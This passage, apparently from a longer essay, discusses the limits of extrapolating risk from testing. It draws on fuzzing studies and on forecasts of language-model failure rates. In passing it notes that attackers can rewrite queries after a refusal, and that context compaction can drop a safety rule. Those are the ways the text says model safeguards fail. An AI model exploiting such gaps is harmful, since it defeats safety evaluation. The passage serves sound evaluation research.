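Estimates can also be too high. A single input usually runs many pieces of code, so if testers count each piece as a separate species, one unusual input can add hundreds of new ones. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth input takes a long, unexplored route and raises the estimated probability from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that ran at least one piece of code no other input ran, and the estimate rises only from 0.02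 to 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the older method's.

### The rising cost of new discoveries

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran fuzzers on nearly 300 programs for a total of more than four years of processor time to study how discoveries slow down. Each time the number of inputs doubled, the fuzzers found roughly the same number of additional vulnerabilities, or fewer. Finding a fixed number of new vulnerabilities therefore takes exponentially more machine time. For example, if going from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million reveals five new critical faults in a month, finding another five in the same time would take 250 million machines.

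Finding the same faults again is much easier, because twice as many machines can find them in half the time. So a developer who needed a lot of machine time to find a fault can't assume that an attacker who knows where to look will need as much.

The researchers estimated the results for millions of machines by rescaling the times recorded in their existing runs, assuming that machines could share discoveries instantly. Real machines would do somewhat worse.

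The pattern makes sense if some faults are much rarer than others. Suppose one fault takes about 1,000 inputs to find, another 2,000, another 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then finds one more fault, much as larger token budgets let models complete harder tasks in AISI's cyber tests. If all the faults were equally rare, the fuzzer would find most of them at around the same time and the pattern would not hold.

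A steady trend can change. When Böhme and Falk fuzzed libxml2, coverage rose unexpectedly, so they extended the runs to 90 days. On a logarithmic scale, the results followed one straight line and then a different one. A forecast based only on the first phase could not have predicted the second.

Records from OSS-Fuzz show that fuzzing sessions find bugs less often as a project accumulates more of them. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million sessions on 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The share fell to 4.9% by the 26th session and then stayed around 2.2%, even after thousands of sessions.

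If each doubling in the number of sessions revealed the same number of bugs, the share would have fallen to about 1.4% by the 26th session and 0.04% by the 1,000th. The slower fall doesn't refute Böhme and Falk, because they tested fixed versions of programs, while OSS-Fuzz tests software that developers keep changing. An earlier study that Shirai and colleagues cite found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing. A forecast for one version of a program can therefore be out of date as soon as the code changes.

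### When the tests stop resembling real use

The forecasts for language models and those for fuzzing both assume that the test inputs are drawn in the same way as the larger set. Jones and colleagues increased the number of queries but kept their source the same. Real attackers can read a refusal and rewrite their next query to get round it, and ordinary users may put a model to new uses. Either could raise the risk far above the forecast.

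*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate for fuzzing to attackers who have no more than roughly the tester's resources and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. The estimate does not cover an attacker who writes an input by hand, as Ormandy did for NSS.

Böhme also notes that the statistical claims apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, so a size limit restricts the forecast as well as the test. With dav1d, the estimated risk could have fallen close to zero as the fuzzer made fewer new discoveries, while the danger from frames above the harness's limit stayed the same.

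### More inputs and longer inputs

All these methods forecast what more inputs of the same kind would reveal. A tester who wants to know about longer inputs has to extrapolate over length instead, which requires separate evidence. The table shows two made-up models, one that gets gradually worse and one that fails in every conversation of more than 50 turns:

| Turns in conversation | Failure rate, gradual decline | Failure rate, threshold at 50 turns |
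|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 80 | 1.6% | 100% |

A tester limited to 40 turns could notice that the first model's failure rate doubles when conversation length doubles, and correctly forecast 1.6% at 80 turns. But no number of short conversations would let the tester forecast what the second model does after 50 turns.

Integer overflows, such as the one in the 16-bit newline counter, behave like the second model. Language models often change more gradually, but the systems around them can also have thresholds, such as the point where context compaction removes a safety rule.

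A gradual trend can also stop, as GPT-4o's decline did after the first 500 words of added text in the LongSafety tests. A forecast from that first drop would have been too pessimistic.

The method of Jones and colleagues could partly account for length if the testers sampled real conversations without a length limit. Long conversations would then appear in the sample as often as in real use, and if they were riskier, they would tend to be among the ten highest scores. But if only one conversation in 10,000 is long enough to cause a failure, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the testers would fit the line entirely to shorter conversations.

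Testers can check a forecast by withholding some of their results. For example, they can fit the formula to 100 queries and see how well it predicts the highest elicitation probability among another 1,000. They can also use conversations of up to 20 turns to forecast the failure rate at 40. If the forecast is poor, they have good reason not to extrapolate further. An accurate forecast supports a modest extrapolation if the trend is gradual, but failures could still rise sharply at some point beyond the longest test.

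Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast during deployment, using the queries people send. This would help testers notice when users change their behaviour or when the highest elicitation probability rises faster than expected. Testers would still have no warning of a threshold that no user had yet reached.
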